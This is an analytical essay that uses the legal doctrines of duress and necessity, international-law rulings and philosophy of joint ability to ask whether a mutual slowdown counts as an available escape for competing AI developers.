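# Does an Escape That Needs Rivals' Cooperation Count as Available to an AI Developer?

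## What is an available escape, and why is a mutual slowdown a hard case?

Duress is the plea that a threat left a person no fair chance to refuse a wrongful act. A bank clerk who opens the vault for a robber with a gun has helped in a theft, but few people would blame her. One limit on the plea is the escape condition, under which duress fails if the person had a reasonably safe way to avoid both the threatened harm and the wrongful act. For example, a clerk who knew she could slip out by a back door did not need to open the vault.

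The companies that train the most capable AI models ("developers") often defend their pace with a competitive plea that a developer that slows down alone only hands the lead to less careful rivals, and the dangerous systems arrive anyway. An obvious escape would be for all developers to slow down together, but no single developer can bring that about. Whether the escape condition defeats the plea depends on whether an escape that needs rivals' cooperation counts as available.

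No court has applied duress to the AI race, and the plea would fit the criminal law badly. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Defences* (2018), a guide for prosecutors in England and Wales, notes that every authority recognising duress has involved a threat of death or serious injury. The person making the threat must also have demanded the particular crime. In *R v Cole*, which the guide cites, a man who robbed building societies to repay a violent loan shark could not plead duress, because the lender had demanded money but had not told him to rob anyone. A developer that fears losing its position, and that no rival has ordered to do anything, would meet neither requirement. The question here is therefore only the moral one of whether outsiders may fairly blame a developer for racing. The criminal cases help because judges have had to decide, on detailed facts, when a frightened person could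 fairly have been expected to escape.

### Excusing an act and justifying it

Necessity, a plea related to duress, is the claim that a wrongful act was the only way to avert a worse harm. The U.S. Supreme Court explained the traditional distinction in *United States v. Bailey* (1980). A person who breaks a dike because someone threatens to kill him pleads duress, while a person who breaks it to protect more valuable property from flooding pleads necessity. The court added that modern cases tend to blur this distinction. English judges also blur it, and often call necessity "duress of circumstances".

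Duress and necessity reflect the difference between excusing an act and justifying it. A justified act was the right thing to do in the circumstances, while an excused act was wrong but the person who did it does not deserve the blame. Duress is an excuse. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Duress*, a set of model directions for judges in New South Wales, describes the plea to jurors as one that excuses what would otherwise be a crime. Necessity is closer to a justification, at least where it rests on a choice of the lesser evil. Justice Blackmun, who dissented in *Bailey*, described its rationale as a balancing of harms. The distinction is not strict, since the classic English definition of necessity also uses the word "excused".

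Developers use both kinds of argument, sometimes together. "Any company in our position would do the same" is an excuse, while "Better that we lead than somebody worse" is a justification. The justification is the stronger claim, because if it is correct, the developer has done nothing wrong.

The escape condition applies to both defences. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that, under any definition of them, they fail if there was "a reasonable, legal alternative to violating the law". The reasons differ a little. The excuse fails because a person with a safe exit was not really forced, while the justification fails because a harmful act is not the lesser evil when a harmless option is open.

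### The escape condition in three cases

In 1969 two young women in Salford, Linda Hudson, 17, and Elaine Taylor, 19, were the main prosecution witnesses against a man accused of a pub wounding. A group of men, including one with a reputation for violence, told Hudson they would cut her up if she testified against the defendant, and she told Taylor. At the trial the women saw the man with the violent reputation in the public gallery. They lied, the defendant went free, and they were prosecuted for perjury. The trial judge told the jury that the women could not rely on duress, because nobody could have hurt them in a courtroom with police present. The Court of Appeal quashed their convictions in *R v Hudson and Taylor* (1971). It reasoned that the men could have carried out the threat in the streets that night, and that the jury should have decided whether the threat overbore the women's will.

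The Crown also argued in that appeal that anyone who had a chance to ask the police for protection, and did not take it, should lose the plea of duress. The judges rejected so strict a rule because it ignored whether the police could have given effective protection. They held that the plea fails on proof that the accused passed up an opportunity "reasonably open to him to render the threat ineffective". A jury must consider the person's age and circumstances, and the risks of taking the opportunity. The court left it to a jury to decide whether the police could have protected Hudson and Taylor effectively.

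*Bailey* concerned four federal prisoners who climbed out of a window of the District of Columbia jail in August 1976 and stayed at large for one to three and a half months. They offered evidence of beatings, death threats, smoke from fires that guards left burning and, in one man's case, poor treatment for epilepsy. The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether conditions in the jail could have excused their leaving. The majority reasoned that escape is a continuing offence, so the men also had to account for staying away. That required evidence of a bona fide effort to surrender once the pressure had lost its force, and messages through unnamed friends were not enough. One prisoner, Ralph Walker, testified that he had telephoned the FBI three times to negotiate. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the majority, found Walker's case much closer than the rest but still ruled against him, because Walker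 remained free for about two months after his last call.

Justice Blackmun accepted that, to be excused for escaping, a prisoner must have had no reasonable, less drastic alternative, but he doubted that prisoners have many. A complaint to the guards could bring retaliation, and Clifford Bailey had testified that guards beat him after he brought a lawsuit. Surrender would probably have returned the men to the same jail and the same danger. Blackmun's disagreement with the majority was largely about the facts of prison life and who should judge them.

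Aytach Hasan had worked as a driver and minder for a woman who ran an escort agency. According to his evidence, her violent boyfriend ambushed him outside his home in January 2000 and threatened to harm him and his family unless he emptied a safe in a stranger's house. An accomplice who said he had a gun drove him there. Hasan broke in with a knife but failed to open the safe, and later said he had no chance to go to the police. The trial judge asked the jury whether he could have avoided acting as he did without harm coming to his family, and they convicted him. According to the e-lawresources case summary, *R v Hasan*, the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, partly because it saw no sign on the facts that he could have taken evasive action. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, restored the conviction in *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005) and approved of putting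 evasive action to the jury as a separate question.

*Hasan* made the condition stricter where a threat is slow. In a passage that the Crown Prosecution Service gives prosecutors, Lord Bingham said that where a person does not expect the harm to follow at once or almost at once, there may be little doubt that he could have gone to the police or found some other way out. In the later case of *R v Batchelor*, the accused could have gone to the police at any time over two and a half years, and duress did not reach the jury. This is a problem for developers, because a rival overtakes them over months, which leaves time to look for a way out.

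Hasan's jury also had to consider whether he had put himself in a position where he knew threats were likely. Critics could make a similar argument against developers, since nobody forced them to enter the race. That would be a separate ground for rejecting the plea and wouldn't settle whether the developers had a way out once they were racing.

### What makes a way out available

In these cases, a way out is "available" only if the person could have taken it and it had a real prospect of working. In *United States v. Boomer*, a prison-escape case that the majority cited in *Bailey*, the trial judge's instructions, reproduced on Justia, said that a prisoner need not complain to the authorities again if a history of futile complaints made any benefit "illusory". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defenses -- Duress*, a page of its manual for prosecutors, similarly refers to a "reasonable and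 viable alternative".

Whether an escape is available also depends on what the person knows, as the High Court's decision in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Mullally* (2006) shows. Anne Mullally had gone to help her sister, whose partner assaulted and threatened her. She called the police, left before they came, and drove off with too much alcohol in her blood. As she passed the house again, her daughter saw that officers had arrived, but Mullally kept driving. The magistrates acquitted her because her fear was genuine and lasted the whole journey. The High Court accepted that she was afraid, but told them to convict because a reasonable person would have relied on the police for protection once she knew they were there. The judges did not criticise her for driving away at the start, but within about half a mile her driving had become inexcusable because she had learned that the police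 had arrived. The LCCSA's note on *R v A* (2003), from a London association of criminal solicitors, reports a related rule that the opportunity to escape must be assessed as it stood at the time of the crime.

The remaining element is safety, and the courts require only that an escape be reasonably safe. Under *Hudson and Taylor*, the risks of taking an escape help determine whether it was available. *Mullally* adds that the accused's own estimate of those risks is not final. Her fear of the partner was real, but nothing suggested that he was armed or that the officers could not handle him.

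In each of these cases, the judges had in mind a step that one person could take. Hudson could have spoken to an officer before she gave evidence, the prisoners could have walked into a police station, and Mullally could have stopped the car. Most of these steps work only if officers listen to the frightened person, believe her and protect her. The courts still counted such steps, and treated the likely response of the police as a fact to estimate. So an escape can be available even though its success depends on what others do.

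But police officers have a standing duty to help, and they help a witness without waiting to hear what anyone else will do. In the English cases, they also had no part in the threat. *Bailey* fits less well, because the authorities who would have received the prisoners could have sent them back to the jail they had fled. Walker said the FBI agent would not rule this out. Even so, a fugitive can give himself up without anyone's agreement.

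### Developers A and B

Suppose two developers, A and B, are racing. Each says it races because the other does, and would slow down if the other did. Suppose also that racing is wrong because it exposes the public to dangers that safety researchers don't have time to catch. (If racing were harmless, neither would need an excuse.) Finally, suppose A fears more than lost profit, because B alone will shape the technology if A falls behind, and A sincerely believes B is careless.

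A can slow down unilaterally, limiting its own pace whatever B does, without anyone's consent. This lets A refuse the wrongful act but doesn't remove the threatened harm, so it is not a safe avenue of escape in the sense used in the cases. A critic may reply that A should bear the loss, since English courts ask whether a sober person of reasonable firmness would have given in, and such a person endures a good deal. If the critic is right, the plea fails on that ground. The harder question of escape arises only if the harm A fears is grave enough to count.

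A can also seek a mutual slowdown, an arrangement in which both developers limit their pace. This would avoid both the wrongful act and the threatened harm. But it is a joint escape, which works only if enough other parties take it too, and here B must accept it. It is as if Hudson's only protection had been an agreement with the man in the gallery, who had threatened her only because he feared what she might do to him. Each developer's racing threatens the other, and each needs the other's restraint to escape.

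The tests in the cases do not settle whether a mutual slowdown is an available escape. A knows about the slowdown, and it would be reasonably safe once both A and B had joined, but it is unclear whether A could take it. One answer is no, because A controls only its own half. Both companies could then plead that they had no way out, although together they had one. Another answer is yes, because the only obstacle is the choices of two companies that both claim to want the slowdown. A could then lose its plea because B refused, which A had no power to prevent.

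Part of the difficulty comes from confusing a mutual slowdown with an attempt at one. Whether a mutual slowdown is available to A depends on what B would do, but A can attempt one by itself. It can propose terms, state publicly the conditions on which it would slow down, or offer B a way to check that A has slowed down. *Bailey* relied on a similar distinction. The majority asked whether the prisoners had surrendered "or offered to surrender", so an honest offer could count even if nothing came of it.

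Whether A *must* make the attempt is a separate question, since people are not obliged to do everything they can do. An attempt might be hopeless, like one more complaint to officials who have ignored all the others, or dangerous, as Blackmun thought complaints were for prisoners.

Much then depends on who must resolve the doubt about how B would have answered. In England the prosecution must disprove duress beyond reasonable doubt, and Hasan's jury could reject his plea on this ground only if they were sure that he could have avoided the crime. By that standard, A keeps its plea as long as nobody knows what B would have answered. Under *Bailey*, the accused must first produce evidence of an effort of his own, and statements of future good intentions are not enough. By that standard, A needs evidence of its own effort. The choice of standard matters more for A than it did for Hasan, because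 A can often reduce the doubt by asking B. If A gets the benefit of a doubt that it could have cleared up, it has a reason not to ask.

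## Has any court or legal body counted an option that needs another party's agreement?

The judges in the criminal cases did not have to decide whether an escape counts when a rival must agree to it. International tribunals have faced that question, because much of what a state can do in an emergency depends on other states, and their answers differ. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state's plea of necessity can fail because cooperation with other states was a way out. In a trade dispute about online gambling, however, an appeal tribunal refused to hold a state's failure to negotiate against it. Other rulings take a middle position and require a state to make an honest effort to reach agreement, but not to succeed.

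### The "only way" in the law of state responsibility

A state that breaks an obligation to another state can sometimes plead necessity. The standard statement of the rule is Article 25 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a body of lawyers that the UN General Assembly set up to codify international law. Under Article 25, the breach must have been "the only way" to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. It also must not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole.

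The Commission reads "only" strictly in its commentary on the article. A state loses the plea if other lawful means are available, "even if they may be more costly or less convenient". These include conduct "available through cooperative action with other States or through international organizations". The Commission gives the example of conservation measures that a regional agency adopts for a fishery. A state that seized foreign boats to save a fish stock could therefore lose its plea because the agency's measures offered another way to save the stock, even though the state could not have adopted them by itself.

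A 1995 dispute between Canada and Spain could have tested this question. Canada believed that the regional organisation for the north-west Atlantic had failed to protect the fish stocks of the Grand Banks, and Canadian officials seized a Spanish ship, the *Estai*, on the high seas. Canada said the arrest was necessary to stop overfishing. Spain replied that conservation could not justify an arrest that violated the organisation's own convention, which Canada had joined. The International Court of Justice held that it had no jurisdiction, so it did not decide whether cooperation through such an organisation still counts as an available option when one party thinks that cooperation has failed.

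The same court did apply the "only way" test in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed by treaty to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary suspended and later abandoned its share of the work, arguing that dangers to the environment and to Budapest's drinking water made this necessary. The court accepted that customary law recognises necessity but rejected Hungary's plea. It found the dangers too uncertain and was not convinced that stopping the work was the only course open. For example, Hungary could have purified the river water, although that would have cost more.

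The court added that ongoing negotiations might have led to a review of the project and longer deadlines. It counted these talks against Hungary, even though their outcome was uncertain and Hungary could not have settled them alone. The remark probably did not decide the case, since the court had already found other means that Hungary could have used. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, cites the remark to support the more general point that the longer a state has before the harm arrives, the more likely cooperative responses are to exist. Lord Bingham reasoned similarly about slow threats in *Hasan*.

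A strict reading of "only" could defeat every plea, because a critic can nearly always imagine some other course. This happened to Argentina when foreign investors brought claims against it after its financial collapse in 2001. In one case, *CMS*, the tribunal noted that economists had proposed several other policies and concluded that Argentina's measures were not the only way. Manton objects that the tribunal never asked whether the alternatives would have worked. One was to replace the peso with the dollar, and it is doubtful that Argentina still had the reserves to do so. He proposes counting an alternative only if it was feasible and effective.

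A committee reviewing another Argentine award, *Enron*, considered how certain an alternative must be. It imagined an unlawful measure with a 90 per cent chance of being 90 per cent effective and a lawful one with a 50 per cent chance of being 60 per cent effective, and asked whether the state must choose the lawful one. Manton thinks tribunals cannot weigh probabilities that precisely. He would ask only whether the alternative passes a minimum threshold of effectiveness.

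A mutual slowdown is hard to assess under this test, because it would work well if B joined and fail if B refused. Manton would let a tribunal use hindsight in judging what alternatives a state had, because the other state, which is usually innocent, should not suffer for a mistake. By that standard, A could not rely on a sincere belief that B would refuse if B would in fact have agreed.

### Antigua's offer to talk

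The WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2005), usually called *US – Gambling*, points the other way. The Appellate Body hears appeals in disputes between members of the World Trade Organization. Antigua and Barbuda had complained that three American federal laws shut its online gambling companies out of the United States, contrary to American trade commitments. The United States relied on an exception for measures "necessary to protect public morals or to maintain public order", arguing that remote gambling carried particular risks of money laundering, fraud, and compulsive and underage gambling.

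The panel that first heard the case agreed that the interests were vital and that the laws helped to protect them. But it found that the United States had refused Antigua's invitation to consult or negotiate. In the panel's view, a state had to have "explored and exhausted" the reasonably available alternatives before it could call its ban necessary, so the United States had a duty to consult Antigua before it imposed the ban and while the ban was in force.

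The WTO Appellate Body reversed this finding. It reasoned that consultations are "by definition a process, the results of which are uncertain", so a tribunal cannot compare them with a ban. The comparison matters because a measure is necessary only if no other reasonably available measure would achieve the same end. A tribunal can assess whether a licensing scheme would keep out money launderers as well as a ban would, but it cannot assess this for talks whose outcome is unknown.

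The refusal to consult had been the panel's only reason for denying that the laws were necessary, so the Appellate Body held that they were. (The United States still lost on a separate point, because it could not show that it treated foreign and domestic betting on horse races alike.)

The ruling also divided the burden of proof. The defending state must first offer evidence and argument that its measure is necessary. It does not have to list every alternative and show that each would fail, which the WTO Appellate Body called an impracticable and often impossible burden. If the complaining state then proposes a particular alternative, the defending state must show why it was not reasonably available. An alternative is not reasonably available if it is merely theoretical, if the defending state is not capable of taking it, if it would impose an undue burden such as prohibitive costs, or if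 it would not let that state achieve its chosen level of protection. Apart from talks, Antigua had proposed no measure that the panel could treat as an alternative to the ban, so the American defence stood.

Suppose a critic applied these rules to developers A and B. If B had publicly accepted a specific limit on training, the critic could point to it, and A would have to explain why it could not join. If the critic said only that A should have talked to B, A would not have to respond. Both criminal standards differ from this. In England, A might keep its plea merely because B's answer was unknown. Under *Bailey*, A would have to produce evidence of its own effort, as the prisoners in that case had to.

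### Do the two answers conflict?

Some of the difference comes from the rules the two bodies applied. The Commission made the conditions in Article 25 strict because it meant the plea to be a rare exception, and one that could excuse the breach of almost any international obligation. A state cannot use the plea if it had another option, even a more expensive one. Under the trade exception, a prohibitive cost makes an alternative unavailable. A mutual slowdown that was certain but ruinously expensive might therefore count as available under Article 25 but not under the trade rule, because of its cost rather than the need for B's agreement.

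The two bodies also considered different kinds of cooperation. The Commission's fisheries agency already exists and can adopt a definite measure, such as a catch limit, whereas Antigua offered only talks. Akbar (2007), in *The “Necessary” Connection Between the Duty to Negotiate and Least Restrictive Measures*, a New York University working paper, sets out two readings of *US – Gambling* that depend on this difference. On the broad reading, a tribunal may never consider negotiation when it decides whether a measure was necessary. On the narrow reading, the Appellate Body rejected only a free-standing duty to negotiate, so a tribunal could still count a negotiated measure if it could point to one that states had reached on the same or a similar problem. Akbar finds difficulties with both readings but thinks the narrow one is closer to the Appellate Body's approach in earlier cases.

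One of those cases was *US – Gasoline*. American rules on gasoline quality let domestic refiners use their own past figures as a baseline but held foreign refiners to a fixed standard. The United States argued that it could not easily check data abroad. The Appellate Body ruled against it, finding that governments already used established techniques to check such data and that the United States had not adequately explored cooperation with Venezuela and Brazil, whose refiners the rule affected. Those techniques needed foreign governments' cooperation, but they were definite enough for a tribunal to assess.

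On the narrow reading, *US – Gambling* fits the Commission's commentary fairly well. An option that depends on someone else's cooperation can count if it is a definite measure. The Danube talks are harder to fit, because the International Court of Justice mentioned them as a reason against Hungary even though they had produced no measure when Hungary stopped work and might never have produced one. Hungary was already negotiating with its treaty partner, while the United States had not begun to talk to Antigua, but that difference shows only that the Danube talks were more likely to succeed. Their result was still uncertain, so if uncertainty rules out talks with Antigua, it should rule out the Danube talks too.

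The conflict is therefore smaller than it first appears, but it remains. For developers, the most important question is whether a slowdown has known terms that B has shown it will accept, or is only a possible result of talks. A slowdown with such terms resembles the Commission's fisheries agency, and A would have trouble denying that it was available. One that talks might produce is closer to Antigua's invitation. The Appellate Body did not consider Antigua's willingness to talk enough, so B's willingness to meet would not by itself make a slowdown available to A.

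### A duty to try

Lawyers distinguish a duty of conduct, which requires a proper effort, from a duty of result, which requires the outcome. A doctor usually has a duty to treat a patient with care, but not to cure her. Some international rulings treat another party's agreement similarly.

The *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration (1990) arose after French agents sank a Greenpeace ship in Auckland harbour in 1985. France and New Zealand later agreed that two of the agents, Major Alain Mafart and Captain Dominique Prieur, would spend three years on the Pacific atoll of Hao and not leave without both governments' consent. France flew Mafart to Paris for medical treatment in December 1987. It removed Prieur in May 1988, when she was pregnant and her father was dying. New Zealand had not consented to either departure.

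For an emergency to excuse France, the tribunal required, among other things, a good-faith effort to obtain New Zealand's consent. It held that France did not breach its obligations by removing Mafart, but did by failing to send him back. Removing Prieur was a breach, partly because France had not tried in good faith to obtain consent. So France could act without New Zealand's consent in a real emergency, but it still had to try to get it. The duty to seek consent was easier to establish here than it would be between developers, because the two governments' agreement already required consent.

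The *US – Shrimp* dispute concerned an American ban on shrimp from countries whose fishing methods did not adequately protect sea turtles. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban served conservation but found that the United States had applied it in a discriminatory way. Akbar explains that one of several reasons for this finding was that the United States had concluded a treaty on sea turtles with other countries in the Americas but had made much less effort to negotiate with the Asian exporters. The treaty was also evidence that a negotiated solution was possible.

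The United States then made its rules more flexible and opened serious negotiations with the Asian countries. Malaysia argued that the United States had to conclude an agreement, not just negotiate. A compliance panel disagreed in 2001, and the Appellate Body upheld its ruling. The United States could keep the ban provisionally without an agreement as long as it continued making serious, good-faith efforts to reach one, and a panel could reassess those efforts at any time.

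One good reason to stop short of a duty of result is that it would give each of the other parties a veto. They could refuse for any reason, or demand unrelated concessions in return for signing. Akbar illustrates the problem with an earlier trade ruling about tuna and dolphins, which he reads as allowing only measures that several states had agreed on. If A's plea depended on actually obtaining a slowdown, B could use its veto to exploit A.

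A duty of conduct avoids both unattractive results in the case of A and B. A would not lose its plea merely because B refused. But neither A nor B could plead that it had no way out if it had never asked the other.

A party that only has to try to reach an agreement can pretend to negotiate, and Akbar criticizes *US – Shrimp* on this ground. Once the compliance panel had accepted the American ban, the United States could preserve it by what he calls "fake negotiating", and the Asian countries had little to gain by proving that the talks were insincere. He would impose a duty to negotiate only where a tribunal had found actual discrimination and a less restrictive measure was available, and he would require the talks to produce such a measure.

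He softens his proposal by allowing for a partner that refuses to cooperate. In *US – Gasoline*, he notes, the complaining countries had a reason to negotiate honestly. If they obstructed the talks, a later panel might decide that the cooperative techniques were unavailable and let the American rule stand. That incentive would be much weaker between developers. Venezuela and Brazil wanted to sell gasoline on better terms, so they stood to lose if the American rule survived. B might not care whether outsiders excuse A for racing, and might even prefer that A's offer fail.

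Akbar instead objects that, on the broad reading of *US – Gambling*, a duty to negotiate would hardly ever arise in cases about whether a measure was necessary. The ruling also seems to weaken the incentive to negotiate, since a state with an otherwise sound defence loses nothing by declining an invitation to talk. A defender could answer that the ruling gives the complaining state a reason to bring a concrete proposal instead, which is a fair answer between governments because they can draft proposals for each other. But the people whom a race endangers are mostly members of the public, who are badly placed to work out terms that A and B would both accept. The developers know far more about what they could limit and verify, so a rule that leaves outsiders to produce the proposal would excuse the parties best able to make one.

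These rulings support a duty to try only if someone can tell a serious attempt from a token one. What a serious attempt by a developer would involve is a separate question.

### States that helped to cause their own emergency

Article 25 also bars a state from pleading necessity if it "has contributed to the situation of necessity". The International Law Commission explains that the contribution must be substantial, not merely incidental or peripheral. Hungary would have failed on this ground too, because the International Court of Justice held that it had helped to bring about the situation it relied on. Hungary had known from the start that the dams needed environmental safeguards. It first slowed the work, later asked to speed it up, and soon afterwards stopped it.

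The Argentine cases show how uncertain this bar is. The tribunal in *CMS* held that government policies had contributed substantially to the crisis, even though outside events had made it worse. In *Impregilo*, a majority held that a state need not have intended the crisis, since "well-intended but ill-conceived policies" could be enough. The tribunal in *Continental Casualty*, applying an emergency clause in an investment treaty, asked instead whether Argentina had behaved reasonably. It gave weight to the International Monetary Fund's support for Argentina's policies.

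Manton argues that the bar should apply only when a state intended to create the emergency or knew that its acts were virtually certain to create one. He borrows an example that West Germany gave at the United Nations in 1980. In it, a state carelessly fails to mark a reef, and an oil tanker runs aground there. If bombing the wreck is the only way to protect the coast from the oil, forbidding the bombing because of that carelessness would be unfair.

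Suppose A helped start the race by launching a powerful model, and B sped up in response. Under the *Impregilo* majority's approach, A could lose its plea even if it had meant well and even if B would have refused every offer to slow down. A small company that joined later might keep its plea because its contribution was peripheral. Under Manton's approach, A would lose the plea only if it had wanted a race or had known that one was virtually certain to follow, not if it had merely thought one likely.

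The stricter approach has an odd consequence when two leaders, A and B, are racing and each pleads the other's pace as its emergency. If both contributed substantially to the emergency, both would lose their pleas, and nobody would need to ask whether they had a joint escape. That may be the right result for an excuse, since people are generally less sympathetic to someone who helped create the pressure they were under. It is less convincing for a justification. If A's racing does prevent a worse harm, A can be blamed for its earlier mistakes, but those mistakes do not make it better for A to stop now.

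A successful plea of necessity does not necessarily free a state of all responsibility. The International Law Commission left open whether the state must still compensate those who suffer loss, and Hungary accepted that it would owe compensation even if its plea succeeded. Similarly, a developer could be right to keep racing and still owe something to the people it exposes to danger.

### How far the analogy reaches

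None of these rules binds a developer. The International Law Commission limited its articles to the responsibility of states and left out that of "other non-State entities". The trade rules bind the members of the World Trade Organization, so the parties to the online betting dispute were the United States and Antigua, not gambling companies. The cases could apply directly to governments that break an international obligation in order to stay ahead in AI, but only their reasoning might apply to companies.

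*US – Gambling* differs from the AI developer's situation in part because the state that wanted to negotiate was the one the ban harmed, and it posed no threat to the United States comparable to the one AI developers pose to each other. The Commission's fishery is a closer comparison because states that fish the same waters deplete the stock together, and each needs the others to limit their catch.

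In the fishery example, the Commission assumed that a competent agency already existed, and two companies may have no such agency. States can create one by treaty, but rival companies that agree to limit what they produce may break competition law. The Commission counted only means that were "otherwise lawful", so an agreement that broke the law would not count as an alternative under Article 25.

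Someone must also be able to check whether an effort was real. Malaysia could ask a panel to examine, using the record of the talks, whether the United States was still negotiating seriously. A developer that claims to have sought a slowdown does not have to answer to such a panel.

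## Can rivals be able to do together what none of them can do alone?

The courts and tribunals asked whether an escape was available to a single party, such as a witness, a prisoner or a state, but a mutual slowdown requires both A and B. Philosophers have discussed whether a group can have an option that none of its members has, mostly in connection with the principle that "ought implies can".

Under this principle, an agent has a duty to do something only if the agent can do it. Albertzart (2025), in *Joint Abilities*, uses a common version that requires the agent to have both the ability and the opportunity at the time of the duty. For example, a person who is unable to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds has no moral duty to do so. The escape condition depends on a similar idea, since nobody would blame the bank clerk for failing to leave by a locked back door.

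The principle is fairly easy to apply to one person, or to one company, whose board can decide what it will do. But A and B have no common board, and nobody can decide for both, so it is unclear what it would mean for the pair to choose a slowdown. Albertzart thinks this is a serious difficulty because having an ability normally includes being able to choose whether to use it. If the pair can choose only by acting jointly, then explaining its ability to act jointly by its power to choose is circular. She accepts that people can do things together, such as carry a heavy table, but thinks philosophers still have to explain how.

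### What would happen if they tried

Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, interpret "can" as "feasible", so that a person ought to do something only if it is feasible for her. They count an act as feasible if she would have a reasonable probability of success if she tried. Laziness therefore does not make an act infeasible. A man who cannot be bothered to post a letter could still post it, because he would succeed if he tried.

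Suppose that if A and B both tried to slow down, they would have an 80 per cent chance of agreeing on limits and keeping to them. Suppose also that if either tried first, there would be only a 25 per cent chance that the other would try too. Each company's chance of bringing about a mutual slowdown would then be 25 per cent of 80 per cent, or 20 per cent. If the account's "reasonable probability" means at least one half, the slowdown is feasible for the pair but not for either company alone. These numbers are invented, but the same result follows whenever A and B would probably succeed if both tried, and each would probably refuse to join if the other tried first.

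One weakness of the conditional account is that it leaves out whatever might stop the agents from trying. A woman frozen with panic at the top of a ladder might climb down safely if she tried, but her panic stops her from trying. The account is also harder to apply to two agents than to one. The natural reading is that A and B "try" when each tries to do its part, but getting both to do so at the same time is what rivals find difficult.

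### The piano and the coup

Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, works out what a group can do from what its members can do. In her main example, the four men of a furniture removal company drop a piano on a child, who will die unless they lift it. No man can lift it alone, but each can lift a share of the weight, and together that is enough, so the company can lift the piano. If the company had only two members and the piano took four people to lift, the company could not lift it.

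A group may be able to do something that its members cannot do alone. Germany beat England at the 2010 World Cup, but Bastian Schweinsteiger, one of the German players, could not have beaten England by himself.

Lawford-Smith's other main example is whether the German military could have overthrown Hitler. She concludes that it probably could not, although it had weapons, strategic training and physical access to him. There were informants everywhere, the likely penalty for treason was death, and a soldier who did not know whom to trust could not begin to plan a coup without a high risk of being killed. She accepts that a very reckless soldier could have done something, but thinks the soldiers were prevented "for all practical purposes". Since they could not do their parts, the military could not carry out the coup.

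The conditional account would probably give the opposite answer, because if all the soldiers had tried at once, they would very likely have succeeded. Lawford-Smith's answer is better here because it accounts for the danger of starting.

A and B seem more like the furniture movers than the soldiers. Each can limit its own training of new models. A can also offer to slow down only if B does. The offer could hurt A, for example if investors take it as a sign that A is falling behind, but a soldier who made a similar offer to the wrong comrade would have been killed. A usually cites the danger of losing its position to B, but that danger comes from slowing down alone. It gives A a reason not to go first, but does not show that A cannot do its part in a slowdown that B has joined.

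Another philosopher, Zofia Stemplowska, holds that an ability to act also requires "an intentional agent, single or collective", who can perform the action, as Albertzart reports. On this account, some joint requirements that look feasible are not, because no agent can perform the whole action, even though each member could do its part and the parts would add up.

The furniture movers pass this test if their company counts as a collective agent. Four equally strong strangers who happened to be on the stairs might fail it. A and B also fail it on a strict reading, because neither company can carry out a mutual slowdown alone and together they do not form an agent. If they set up a joint body with the power to limit training, that body might count as a collective agent. Applied to A and B, Lawford-Smith's method suggests that they can slow down together now, while the constrained account suggests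 that they must first organise themselves.

The disagreement matters less if organising is easy. Albertzart notes that a group can have an "iterated" ability to do something by first forming a collective agent that can do it. She also quotes a definition by the philosopher Felix Pinkert that allows for such steps. For Pinkert, several agents are directly able to do something together only if exactly one pattern of actions stands out as the way to do it, and each believes that her part is needed. Otherwise they may still be able to do it later if they know that some earlier joint action would put them in that position.

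Pinkert's definition fits A and B well. A slowdown could limit the computing power used in training, delay new releases or restrict the use of AI in AI research, and none of these may be the obvious choice. A and B might then be unable to slow down together today but able to do so in six months if they held talks first. But the talks are also a joint action, so A can't hold them unless B attends.

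Even if A and B both slowed down, that would not prove that they had been able to do so together. Albertzart repeats an example from the philosopher Stephanie Collins in which fifty delegates at a philosophy conference play darts and all happen to hit the bull's eye. They were lucky and would probably fail if they tried again. If late deliveries of computer chips held up both A and B for a year, the pause would likewise not be evidence that they could arrange one.

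### Inability and unwillingness

Now suppose B refuses to slow down. Lawford-Smith considers a similar change to the piano case, in which one of the movers, Kewa, expects the other three to run away because they cannot bear to see a child suffer. If they do, Kewa cannot lift the piano. But Lawford-Smith holds that the company still can, because it has four members who are strong enough to lift it together, and three of them are merely unwilling.

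Lawford-Smith makes a related point about a single person. A procrastinating professor is asked to review a book. It would be best for him to accept and write the review, but if he accepts, he will not write it. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter suggest that what he ought to do depends on which options one considers. If one considers only refusing and accepting without writing the review, he ought to refuse. Lawford-Smith replies that the professor has just one set of options, which still includes writing the review, because his unwillingness does not reduce what he can do.

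For A and B as a pair, B's refusal is like the professor's procrastination, because one of them chooses it and could choose differently. For A alone, the refusal is a fixed fact, like the piano's weight for Kewa. A may be able to influence B's decision but can't make it for B.

A cannot treat its own reluctance in the same way. Suppose A's managers say they would gladly join a slowdown, but the controlling shareholders would never allow it. This might excuse the managers as individuals, but it does not show that A is unable to slow down. The shareholders are part of how A makes decisions, so the company, like the professor, is unwilling.

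Albertzart draws the line between inability and unwillingness differently. In her example of two dancers, if Jane breaks her leg, Hanno keeps his general ability to dance a duet with a suitable partner but loses his specific ability to dance one with Jane. Albertzart thinks this specific ability depends on Jane's willingness as well as her fitness, so Hanno would also lose it if Jane refused to dance. By the same reasoning, A is unable to slow down with B once B refuses.

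That seems right about A. But Albertzart defines a joint ability as a relation between agents, each of whom is able to do the thing with the other. If B's refusal means that A is not able to slow down with B, the pair seems to have lost its joint ability too, at least in the specific sense. Two companies could then make a slowdown unavailable just by not wanting it.

This would be a strange result for the escape condition. Suppose two business partners each hold one of the two keys to a safe, and neither will turn hers because they have quarrelled. Each can truthfully say that she could not open the safe, but it would be odd to say that the pair could not open it when they only had to turn their keys. Albertzart could reply that each partner still has the general ability to open the safe with a willing partner. If so, the general ability is a better guide than the specific one to whether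 a joint escape was available to the pair, because the specific ability disappears as soon as either partner refuses.

### Available to whom?

Whether a mutual slowdown was available therefore depends on who is meant. If B firmly refuses, the slowdown is not available to A, but it may still be available to A and B together, because the only obstacle is a decision that one of them could change. These two claims are consistent, just as Schweinsteiger alone could not have beaten England but Germany could.

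The plea of duress concerns the person who makes it. If A pleads only for itself, B's firm refusal may help A's case, although A could still have attempted a slowdown.

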